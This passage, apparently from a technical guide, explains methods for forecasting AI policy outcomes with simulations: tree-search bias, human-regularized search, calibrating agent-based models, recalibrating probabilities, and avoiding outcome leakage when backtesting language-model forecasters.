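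To correct this, the program can keep a separate average for each branch (0.5 and 0.1 here) and combine them using the true probabilities, which gives the correct value of 0.38. Equivalently, it can weight each release rollout by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and each delay rollout by 0.3/0.1 = 3. A deeper tree needs this correction at every branching point, working from the ends of the branches back to the root, because distorted visit counts lower in the tree also distort the averages above them.

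Reweighting can't help with a branch that received no visits. MCTS also biases its estimates by using the results so far to decide where to go next. If a branch's first few rollouts happen to score low, it gets few further visits, so its average may stay too low. To avoid this bias, an analyst can use the search to find the branches that matter, then estimate their probabilities from new rollouts, with the number of rollouts per branch fixed in advance.

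### Search that stays close to human behaviour

A policy learned from past decisions may fail when incentives change, for example when a new law makes delay much more profitable. People do look ahead to some extent, so a little search might improve predictions of what they will do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a way to add it for the board game Diplomacy. Each simulated player chooses the policy π that maximises

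expected reward − λ × KL(π‖τ).

Here τ is the anchor policy, which a neural network has learned from human games. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. It is the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)), and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The constant λ sets how large the penalty is for departing from human behaviour.

If each action a has a known value Q(a), the solution gives every action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose the company's anchor policy is to release 70% of the time, and that release is worth 0.6 to it and delay 0.4. The forecast then depends on λ as follows:

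| λ | Probability of release | Forecast of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A large λ reproduces the anchor policy, and a small one reproduces the assumption that the company always takes its best action.

AlphaZero's version of MCTS already does something similar, because its learned move probabilities pull the search towards certain moves. Jacob and colleagues replaced these with probabilities learned from human games and ran 50 simulations per move. Search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100 to 1199, perhaps because weaker players plan less. In professional games of Go, it raised the share from 57.8% to 58.5%. When the researchers gave the human move probabilities less influence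 on the search, accuracy for the stronger chess players fell to 52.4%, worse than without search.

Diplomacy players all move at once, and ordinary MCTS is unsound in such games. For each player, Jacob and colleagues took up to 30 likely actions from the anchor policy. Their program then repeatedly adjusted each player's probabilities in response to the other players' probabilities, while the KL penalty kept them near the anchor policy's. With λ at 0.1, the program with search predicted human orders about as accurately as the anchor policy alone, and scored 1.4 times as high against copies of that policy. DORA, an earlier program that learned by playing against itself, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

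*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later program, Diplodocus, which draws λ from a range of values because some players calculate more than others. Diplodocus assumes that everyone stays fairly close to human habits, but uses a low λ to choose its own move. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. This is good evidence that the method works for choosing actions, but the tournament did not score its predictions.

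To use the method for AI policy, a builder would need an anchor policy for each government and company, a value for λ, and an estimate of how much the decision-makers value each outcome. For a cabinet, that estimate is largely guesswork. The method improved predictive accuracy by about one percentage point in chess and Go and not at all in Diplomacy, so a sensible default is to draw other actors' decisions directly from their anchor policies. The builder can add search if it improves predictions of past decisions.

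### Actions that nobody has listed

The rules of chess determine the legal moves, but a government can respond to an AI release in any way that ministers can think of. When a language model generates the options for the search, it often repeats the same one in different words.

Suppose the language model proposes "suspend sales", "order the company to withdraw the model", "ban the model pending tests" and "wait". If the program gives each proposal equal probability, a restriction gets 75% simply because the language model produced three descriptions of one. The builder should merge equivalent options before assigning probabilities, but similar wording is a poor guide to which options are equivalent. "Ask the company to withdraw the model" and "order the company to withdraw the model" differ by one word, but only the order is a restriction.

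Duplicates also waste search effort. The UCT rule gives a bonus to options with few visits, so each new wording of a familiar idea looks unexplored. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simple choice in which every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions. Over a long search, counting visits to each version separately loses m times as much reward as using one count for all the versions. The paper proves a similar result for trees.

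Their remedy estimates how familiar a piece of reasoning is, using a small network attached to the language model. Each time a state comes up, the network trains to predict a new random string of +1s and −1s. After n occurrences, its best prediction is the average of n random strings. The average square of the numbers in that prediction is about 1/n, which gives an estimate of n. Similar states produce similar predictions, so they share a count without anyone grouping them. Using these counts during search instead of the usual ones raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for one small language model and 2.71 for another. Each branch still kept its own average reward, which is important for forecasting too because two similar laws may have different effects.

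A search can also begin with a few options and add more as it goes, a technique called progressive widening. For example, a program might allow 2√N options at a state with N visits, which gives 4 options after 4 visits and 20 after 100. Rare options then appear only at states the search visits often. Each new option needs a probability from the actor's policy, and the other probabilities have to be reduced so that the total remains 1.

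The real government may do something that isn't on the list, however long the list is. The builder can test the list on past cases by counting how often it left out what the government did. If that happened 5% of the time and the listed actions imply a 38% chance of a restriction, the forecast ranges from 36%, if the missing actions never lead to a restriction, to 41%, if they always do. The range widens over several steps.

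### When search is worth its cost

Plain rollouts are enough to estimate the probability of a fairly common event, because with 1,000 of them the sampling error is probably much smaller than the errors in the policies. Search is more useful when the user wants to compare decisions or find rare, serious events.

If a ministry has to make three decisions in a year, with four options each time, it has 64 possible plans. Dividing 10,000 rollouts equally gives each plan about 156, with a sampling error of nearly four percentage points. MCTS can stop sampling the poor plans early and use the remaining rollouts to compare the best few more precisely. It can also let the second and third decisions depend on what has happened by then, which allows far too many conditional plans to list in advance.

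A rare attack might require criminals to steal an AI model (a 2% chance each year) and then use it successfully (5%). The combined probability is 0.1%, so 1,000 plain rollouts contain one attack on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. If the analyst makes the theft happen in half of the rollouts, about 25 will contain an attack. Each of these counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a rollout, so the estimate is still 25 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.1%. The analyst now has 25 examples to read, and the sampling error falls from about 100% of the estimate to about 20%. The estimate still depends on the assumed 2% chance of theft, so if the true chance is 6%, the estimate is too low by a factor of three.

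*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search with language models, finds that the method works best when a program can reliably check the final answer. In mathematics and programming, studies routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over the language model's first answer. In open-ended tasks with no such check, the gains are usually marginal. Search can make results worse when the scores that guide it are only weakly related to the truth.

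In forecasting, a program can easily check whether a simulated history contains a restriction, but not whether that history could really happen. A search for histories with restrictions will therefore find some that depend on mistakes in the world model.

### Why search magnifies a model's errors

Suppose ten options are equally good, and the simulation's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by about 1.5 on average, because it is usually one with a large positive error. The average excess is about 2.5 with 100 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

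The same thing happens when an analyst compares laws. If ten laws have no effect on a 20% risk and each gets 1,000 rollouts, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best-looking law will appear to cut the risk by about two points. Retesting only that law with new rollouts removes this bias.

New rollouts repeat any errors in the world model. For example, if the simulation overestimates how faithfully companies obey reporting rules, a search through hundreds of possible laws will tend to recommend one that relies heavily on such rules. An independently built simulation is a better check on the chosen law than new rollouts.

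Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how many options a noisy score can support. Suppose one option is better than the rest by Δ, and every score has an error with standard deviation σ. Once the number of options exceeds roughly

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

the highest score among the inferior options is, on average, above the score of the good one. The limit is about 8 options when Δ is twice σ. Halving the error raises it to about 3,000, so a builder gains far more from better scores than from a wider search.

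They tested the idea with beam search, a simpler method than MCTS. At each step, beam search extends each of the k best partial answers in k ways and keeps the k best results. Three small language models answered 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One set of runs scored each partial answer by how predictable its text was to the language model that wrote it. The other set used a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps.

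| Language model | Change in accuracy from k = 1 to k = 4, scored by predictability | Change in accuracy from k = 1 to k = 4, scored by trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The predictability score must have been systematically biased toward some wrong answers, perhaps because they were fluent and familiar. Random error alone can't explain the losses, because if the errors are independent and equally large for every option, picking the highest score is never worse on average than picking at random. A forecaster who uses a language model to rate the plausibility of simulated futures risks the same bias, since the model may rate a conventional story above a more likely one.

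### How much search has added in tests

Even in games, deep search often adds less than AlphaZero's success might suggest. In 2020 Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. On a scale where an untrained program scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%, a version that used search during training but not afterwards reached a median of 90.3%. Looking only two steps ahead during training worked reasonably well even in Go and the puzzle game Sokoban. After training, only Go and one control task benefited strongly from further search.

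More search could also lower scores: the median fell by 4.7 points with 625 simulations per move, many more than in training. Errors in the learned world model were not the only obstacle, since replacing it with the real rules raised scores by only about two points over the usual level. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that examined every action, including those MuZero would almost never take. Performance collapsed, even with the real rules, apparently because the program's value estimates for unusual actions were poor. A forecaster looking for rare political events has to rely on similar estimates.

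These programs learned each task from scratch, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge. Recent experiments have mostly given language models a shallow search, in which the model proposes a few actions, predicts the result of each and picks the best. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with five candidate actions per step. The success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 14.5% to between 24% and 25.5%, and GPT-4o's rose from 19% to about 26%. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a web-browsing agent that looked just one step ahead, yet was competitive with tree-search agents and much more efficient.

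Better decisions do not prove that the simulated futures were accurate. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each of 1,590 decision points, language models rated four possible actions, and a planning program determined which was best. Showing the models the true result of each action raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Showing them their own predictions instead changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.1 points.

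In one case the agent was standing at a bin that contained the CD it needed, and one of its options was to go to that same bin. The game would have responded "Nothing happens," but the language model predicted that the agent would arrive and find the CD. This useless move then scored higher than picking up the CD.

Over complete games, however, the same kind of prediction raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as the true results did (88.8%). The predictions helped even though two-thirds of the objects the model imagined finding were not there. Notes that only reminded the model of what it had already seen in each place produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by restating what the model already believed about each option. An AI adviser could therefore make better decisions after "simulating" its options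 and still be a poor forecaster.

Predictions written by a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, did raise the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at single decisions by five points. This is a reason to use one language model as the world model and another to judge the results. Ordinary code should also decide when to run simulations, because *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many language models seldom use a simulator when using one is optional. When they do, they often generate a single future and treat it as certain.

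The most direct test of a language model with MCTS on forecasting comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*. The task is to continue a series of numbers, such as energy use, given its history and a text with relevant news. Their system works as follows:

1. A conventional forecasting model proposes eight continuations for the next stretch of time.
2. A language model decides whether the text is relevant to that stretch. If it is, the language model ranks the continuations, and the search favours those with high ranks and good results so far. If it isn't, the system treats the stretch as a chance event and picks a continuation at random.
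3. The forecasting model completes the series, and the language model scores how well the whole series fits the text.
4. After 64 repetitions, the system draws 25 series from the tree in proportion to their visits, and these form the forecast.

The last step treats visit counts as probabilities. Doing so gave the wrong answer in the release example, but it is easier to defend here because the search favours futures that fit the news rather than futures some actor would like. The counts still depend on the length of the search, so only scoring them against actual outcomes can show whether they are good probabilities.

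On a benchmark of 71 tasks scored with a version of the CRPS, the system's error was 1% to 6% lower than the conventional model's, depending on the models used. Scoring 64 complete series and keeping the 25 with the highest scores, with no tree, did no better than the conventional model and usually did worse. This method got even worse as the number of series grew, because a larger pool contains more bad series with undeservedly high scores. Across two benchmarks, the full system's error was 1% to 3% lower than that of the same system without tree search.

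That small gain took a lot of computation. On the second benchmark, the full system needed about 111 calls to a language model and 81 to 98 seconds per forecast, compared with 64 calls and 22 seconds for scoring complete series. On the first benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B got the best result by reasoning about the text and writing the numbers itself in a single call, with an error of 0.220, against 0.245 for the best version with tree search. The other three language models did much worse than the conventional model when they forecast this way, with errors from 0.322 to 0.593, whereas tree search gave similar results with all four. None of the four had more than eight billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether search would improve the direct forecasts of a much stronger model.

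## Fitting the simulation to past cases

If governments act too quickly in the world model, a longer search cannot correct the error. To find it, the builder has to start the simulation at past dates and compare its results with what happened next. Fitting uses some of those comparisons to adjust the simulation's settings, which are the numbers and options the builder can change. Most fitting methods come from agent-based models of economies, epidemics and animal populations.

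### The procedure

For the release question, the builder would work through these steps:

1. Choose past cases, such as earlier releases of AI models and decisions about other risky products. Each needs a starting date and a record of what followed.
2. Reserve some of the cases for testing, before seeing how the simulation does on any of them.
3. Choose the patterns to reproduce. A pattern is anything measurable in both the record and the simulation, such as the share of cases that ended in a restriction or the usual delay between an incident and an order.
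4. Give each setting a plausible range, using expert opinion or separate data.
5. Draw thousands of combinations of settings from these ranges and run the simulation with each.
6. Keep the combinations whose results come close to the patterns.
7. Run the survivors on the reserved cases.

The builder should reserve whole cases, because neighbouring months of a single crisis resemble each other too closely to provide an independent test.

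In *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) review the many ways of carrying out such steps and find that comparisons between them are mostly inconclusive. One comparison, covering 41 models, found no clear winner. They consider the choice of patterns crucial because it determines which settings the builder can infer from the data. In a model of the labour market, for example, unemployment and wages may reveal little about how hard people look for work, but adding the time it takes to find a job helps. In the release question, the builder can't tell from the share of cases that end in a restriction whether a government reacts strongly to rare incidents or weakly to frequent ones, and so also needs a count of incidents.

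### Two ways to choose the settings

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) estimates how probable each setting is, given the record. In its simplest form, a program draws settings at random, runs the simulation and keeps the settings if the error is below a threshold.

Suppose restrictions followed three of ten past releases, and the simulation's only setting is the chance of a restriction after each release. The program draws 10,000 values evenly between 0 and 100%, simulates ten releases with each value, and keeps the values that produce exactly three restrictions. It keeps about 900. Their average is 33%, and 90% of them lie between 14% and 56%, so ten cases leave a lot of doubt about even one setting. When the simulation has to match several patterns at once, exact matches become rare and the program has to accept near misses. The threshold for a near miss must be loose enough that the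 program doesn't reject almost every run, but strict enough to exclude poor settings.

History matching only rules settings out. It compares the simulation's error with the error expected even from good settings, which has three sources: mistakes in the historical record, random differences between runs, and simplifications in the model. Suppose 20% of firms had adopted a technology by some date, and the three sources have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. Their combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3² + 4²) = 5.4 points. The usual rule rejects errors of more than three standard deviations, or 16 points here, so it would keep settings that produce 30% adoption but reject those that produce 40%. The program then samples more densely among the remaining settings and repeats the test until a round rules out nothing more.

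History matching and ABC work well in sequence. McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, applied history matching and then ABC to a model of territorial birds. This took 3,185 runs, while an earlier study had needed over 11,000 to get similar results with ABC alone. In tests on artificial data, the combined method's 95% ranges contained the true settings slightly less often, 90% to 93% of the time compared with 92% to 97% for ABC alone. The advantage of history matching can be larger when there are many settings. *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (2016) mentions an epidemic model with 22 settings, for which history matching succeeded but a powerful version of ABC found no match.

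### Matching several patterns at once

A simulation can get one pattern right for the wrong reasons. It might produce the correct share of restrictions but have every government act within a week of the release. Ecologists developed pattern-oriented modelling to catch such errors, and *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a general strategy. *Patterns for parameters* (2007) explains that a combination of settings has to come close on every pattern at once, so an excellent match on one cannot make up for a poor match on another. The patterns should describe different aspects of the system, such as individual decisions, their timing and the national totals.

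McCulloch and colleagues used history matching in this way to explain why medium-sized cattle farms were disappearing in Scotland. Their model had four possible influences on farmers: whether they had a successor, whether farming was a secondary source of income, whether they could move into tourism, and whether they could hire a manager. Switching each influence on or off gave 16 versions. The researchers compared each version's results with the numbers of small, medium and large farms from 2000 to 2012. The first round left seven versions and the second left four. All four included successors and secondary income, but they differed in whether they included tourism and managers.

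ABC then favoured the two versions with hired managers, but how strongly depended on the threshold. With the first threshold, 53 of 100 runs of one version passed, and no runs of the other three did. With a slightly looser threshold, most runs of both versions with managers passed, as did fewer than a quarter of the runs of the other two. The four versions could produce different forecasts of how a tax on hired managers would affect farms, even though they simulate similar pasts. The forecast should therefore include all the surviving versions, weighted by how well they fit.

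### A model of the Austrian economy

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of an agent-based model against standard forecasts, in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. Their model represents each of Austria's 8.9 million people, along with its firms, government bodies and a bank. The firms belong to 62 industries that buy from each other. The researchers took most settings directly from national accounts, tax records and regulations, and estimated a few, such as the persistence of export growth, from past data. They did not search for the settings that gave the best forecasts.

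They started the model at 39 successive quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs to forecast up to 12 quarters ahead. The table compares the model's errors in forecasting GDP with those of two statistical baselines. AR(1) predicts a quarter's growth from the previous quarter's growth. VAR(1) predicts each of eight economic series from all eight in the previous quarter.

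| Baseline | Error 1 quarter ahead | Error 4 quarters ahead | Error 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR(1) | 13% higher | 26% lower | 49% lower |
| AR(1) | 2% lower | 6% higher | 3% higher |

The 49% improvement mostly reflects a poor baseline, because the much simpler AR(1) did slightly better than the agent-based model at that range. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The decade contains only about three separate stretches of 12 quarters, so the longest forecasts overlap heavily. The agent-based model did about as well as a standard central-bank model, but the test was slightly too easy. It used revised data, and some of the Austrian tables are published only four or five years after the period they describe.

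When Poledna and colleagues gave the model actual exports, imports and government spending, its 12-quarter error fell by more than half. The statistical models also improved greatly. A forecaster can use the same technique to find out how much of an error comes from outside events. For example, they could give a simulation of AI laws the actual dates of past incidents and have it predict only the governments' responses.

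Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, built a successor to the model by Poledna and colleagues. They used methods related to ABC to fit seven of the new model's settings to the average growth rates of five series, including GDP and investment. In three-year forecasts, the new model had a lower overall error than both AR(1) and the earlier model in 33 of 38 countries. Fitting may account for only part of the gain, because the new model also had a housing market and more realistic households. Fitting did show that some detail was unnecessary, since in all 38 countries it switched off three mechanisms that let firms base their plans and prices on their own circumstances.

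A good forecast for one country is weak evidence that a simulation's mechanisms are right. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) forecast Austrian growth with about 2,000 simulated workers and a single table of trade between industries. The average error was 0.42 percentage points in five years without a crisis, which is comparable to the best professional forecasts, but 1.22 points over all nine years. The nine-year figure is the better guide to accuracy, because forecasters don't know in advance which years will be free of crises. The same model overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.8 in France, a fault that the Austrian results alone would not have shown.

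### Which cases could inform forecasts about AI

Forecasters can fit the simulation to long records of how quickly people and firms adopted earlier technologies, and to the shorter but more relevant record for AI.

| Case | What the records contain | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification | Power used by factories, household connections, output per worker | AI needs new data centres, but users can reach it on devices they already own |
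| Computers | Business investment, prices, household ownership, jobs and wages by occupation | Language models also write and give advice, tasks that earlier software could rarely do |
| The internet | Yearly numbers of users in most countries, dates of laws on privacy and content | Some AI laws put duties on developers before a product's release |
| AI since 2022 | Surveys of firms and workers, release dates, reported incidents, bills and orders | The technology is the same, but the record is short and the models keep changing |

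The older cases are most useful for estimating the delay between a technology's introduction and its wide use. The first central power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. Surveys found computers in 8% of American households in 1984 and 51% in 2000. A simulation fitted only to electrification would probably underestimate how fast AI will spread, because factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors to gain much from them. The builder can test for this error by fitting the simulation to electrification and computers, then checking whether it reproduces the spread of the internet.

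Drug withdrawals and aircraft groundings are closer comparisons for emergency restrictions than any of these technologies. The AI cases are the most relevant, but the builder has to decide what counts as a restriction. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The order was binding, but it concerned privacy, not the new model's abilities. In a set of ten cases, counting it as a restriction could raise the restriction rate from 20% to 30%. The builder should write down the rule for such cases before fitting the simulation and try the alternative afterwards.

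Records from many countries provide less evidence than their number suggests. Fifty countries that adopted the internet in the same decade used the same technology and watched each other. Their records help show how wealth or regulation affects the speed of adoption, but not how much one technology differs from the next, for which the table contains only four cases.

### Why a good fit may mean little

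New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve: the share of users rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The usual formula for the share of users after t years is

share = K / (1 + (K / s − 1) × e^(−rt)),

where K is the ceiling, s the starting share and r the initial growth rate. The table shows three curves that start at 1%.

| Ceiling and growth rate | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 12 years |
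|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0.50 a year | 4.3% | 16.9% | 80% |
| 30%, 0.50 a year | 4.0% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 100%, 0.44 a year | 3.6% | 12.4% | 66% |

After three years, the first two curves differ by 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to detect in a survey of 1,000 firms, where the sampling error at that level is about 0.6 points. Yet one curve ends with almost three times as many users as the other. Another three years of data would separate the first two curves but not the second and third, because a slightly lower growth rate offsets the higher ceiling. A forecaster who keeps only the best-fitting curve may be off by a factor of two. To narrow the range, the forecaster needs evidence about the ceiling, such as the share of firms with work that AI could do.

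Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. *Incorporating additional evidence as prior information to resolve non-identifiability* (2024) gives an example from medicine. The number of people who have a disease at one time can be the same whether the disease progresses and clears up quickly or does both slowly. Surveys of AI use have the same weakness. A product has 10,000 users if 1,000 firms start using it each month and keep it for ten months, or if 500 start each month and keep it for twenty. But if a new law stopped all sign-ups, the product would have 5,000 users five months later in the first case and 7,500 in the second. Forecasters could tell which case is right from a record of how long firms keep the product, but not from the number of users alone.

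Even a small model can need a lot of data. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, simulated a riverside town whose residents may leave after floods or when neighbouring homes stand empty. They generated artificial records with known settings, then tried to recover those settings from the records. Fifty years of records from 25 homes were not enough to estimate the model's four settings precisely. With 100 homes, yearly totals left the estimated effect of floods close to the initial guess, whereas records of each home narrowed it much further. A weaker reaction to floods could also be mistaken for a stronger reaction to empty homes nearby.

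The researchers then fitted a simpler version in which neighbours had no influence. Without that influence, the fitted effect of floods was too large, and the model predicted too many empty homes in later years. A simulation of AI laws could go wrong in the same way if governments copy each other and the builder leaves this out. Copied laws would be counted as responses to incidents, and the simulation would predict too strong a response to the next incident. In the flood study, data on more homes generally helped more than data on more years, which is a reason to collect decisions from many governments, each with its date and circumstances.

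### When the world model is a language model

In a conventional agent-based model, the builder writes the rules and can adjust each one. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the behaviour of language-model agents is instead implicit in what the model learned in training. The builder can still change that behaviour through the wording of the prompts, the mix of personas and fine-tuning, which can adjust billions of numbers inside the model. These are all settings, even if the builder doesn't think of them that way. Matyas and colleagues, for example, were fitting by hand when they gave their agents new memories until enough of them ate the worm.

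A simulation with many adjustable settings can easily fit past cases by luck. Suppose a builder tries 1,000 prompts on ten past cases with yes-or-no outcomes, and every prompt is no better than a coin toss. Any given prompt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will, if their guesses are independent. The builder should therefore record how many prompts were tried and judge the best one only on cases that weren't used to choose it.

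Personas are also difficult to adjust. Taillandier and colleagues describe how simulated people drift towards an average personality even when given detailed life stories, while forceful prompts can turn them into caricatures. Changing a simulated cabinet from 30% to 60% "cautious" ministers may therefore have little effect. If modellers make the prompts more extreme until the cabinet disagrees as often as a real one, the ministers may still disagree in unrealistic ways.

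The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Wiese and colleagues used a million samples for each of eight combinations of their on-off settings. The three-actor simulation described earlier needs 192 language model calls per rollout, so a million rollouts would take 192 million calls. It takes less computation to keep the prompts fixed and fit a few numbers outside the language model, such as the monthly chance of an incident and a factor that raises or lowers every government's chance of acting.

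The builder can try many values of these numbers without new calls by reweighting stored rollouts, the same correction that an uneven search needs. If a new setting raises the chance of an order in some month from 2% to 3%, a rollout with an order in that month counts 1.5 times as much, and one without counts slightly less. Reweighting works for modest changes, but a large change puts most of the weight on a few rollouts. An emulator, a fast statistical model trained to predict the simulation's results, can cover a wider range. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) used emulators to fit an epidemic model to diagnoses and deaths, after four rounds of history matching removed implausible settings.

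Taillandier and colleagues see no methodological support for precise predictions from unconstrained language models. A few numbers from outside sources make the simulation easier to fit, but its forecasts still need to be checked against outcomes.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If a simulation's probabilities are consistently too extreme or too high, the builder can correct them without changing the simulation. A common method uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%:

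corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

A program finds the values of a and b that make the known outcomes of past forecasts most probable. Changing a moves all the forecasts up or down, and a value of b below 1 pulls them towards 50%. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and the 23% forecast from the first section becomes 35%.

A few dozen past forecasts can reveal severe overconfidence, but a precise correction takes hundreds. The table assumes that these values of a and b are correct and that the past forecasts are spread evenly over 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. It shows roughly where the corrected value of a 90% forecast would fall in 95% of samples. The ideal value is 75%.

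| Past forecasts with known outcomes | Corrected value of a 90% forecast |
|---|---|
| 20 | 37% to 94% |
| 50 | 52% to 89% |
| 200 | 64% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 70% to 79% |

With 20 forecasts, the correction could easily make the forecasts worse. The figures also assume independent outcomes, so 200 questions about one crisis would provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. There have not been 200 major AI releases, so the builder has to use forecasts about other subjects, such as product recalls or technology laws, and assume that the simulation is equally overconfident about AI. The builder should leave some past forecasts out when estimating a and b, and use them to test whether the correction improves the Brier score.

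The correction keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as b is positive. If the simulation gives its highest probabilities to the wrong cases, the correction can at best move every forecast close to the average rate, which a forecaster could have used without a simulation.

The values of a and b also apply only to the version of the simulation they were fitted on. After switching to a new language model, the builder has to run the old questions again to refit them, and a newer model's training data is more likely to include the outcomes.

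## Testing on the past, and comparing with direct forecasts

A backtest starts a simulation at a past date, gives it only the information people had then, and scores its forecasts against what happened next. If the simulation contains a language model, the model's training data may include the outcome. For example, a simulated Italian regulator might block ChatGPT in March 2023 only because the training data contained news reports of the block. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a simulation look accurate even if it is useless for forecasting.

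### Running a backtest

For the release question, an analyst could work through these steps:

1. List the cases using a rule that depends only on facts known at the time, such as "every AI model that beat all earlier ones on a chosen test when it came out".
2. Give each case a start date, and write the starting state from documents published before it.
3. Fix the prompts, the settings and the version of the language model. The test cases must not be ones that the builder used for fitting.
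4. Run the rollouts with web search switched off, and record the probability of a restriction.
5. Collect forecasts from simpler methods that use the same documents.
6. Score every method with the Brier score. When estimating the margin of error, treat releases from the same political episode as one case.

The builder's hindsight can also leak into the simulation. A builder who remembers the Italian order will probably include privacy regulators among the actors, but one working in early 2023 might not have thought of them. Only recording forecasts before the events fully prevents this, so testing a twelve-month forecast takes a year.

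### How outcomes leak into a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a backtest can go wrong. The most obvious is that the model's training text can reveal the outcome. This can happen even if the text never mentions the forecasting question, because events influence what people write afterwards. For example, an article about ChatGPT's return to Italy shows that it had been unavailable there.

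Search engines also leak later information, even when the user restricts results to a past period. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Website owners edit old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments show recent material. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although few people connected that date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

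The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses that question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. To avoid it, researchers can keep only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test whatever the answer.

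Questions written from news articles have a related bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small classifier on such questions without giving it any news, and it got up to 80% of four-option questions right, where guessing would get 25%. A builder who collects past AI disputes from memory makes the same mistake, because the releases people remember are the ones that led to restrictions.

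### How much a little leakage matters

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the model recalls the answer. Leakage reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose a model with no leakage would give a restriction a 30% chance, and the restriction happens, for a score of 0.49. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 65% and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.12.

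To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, except that invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions stated the real outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. Seeing the outcome in one report per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and seeing it in 64 reports improved the score by 0.063. With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth. A backtest is therefore least trustworthy for surprising events, which are often the reason for building a simulation.

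Leakage is also hard to detect. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions settled after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's training data is more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones. They proved that no test using only forecasts and outcomes can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage.

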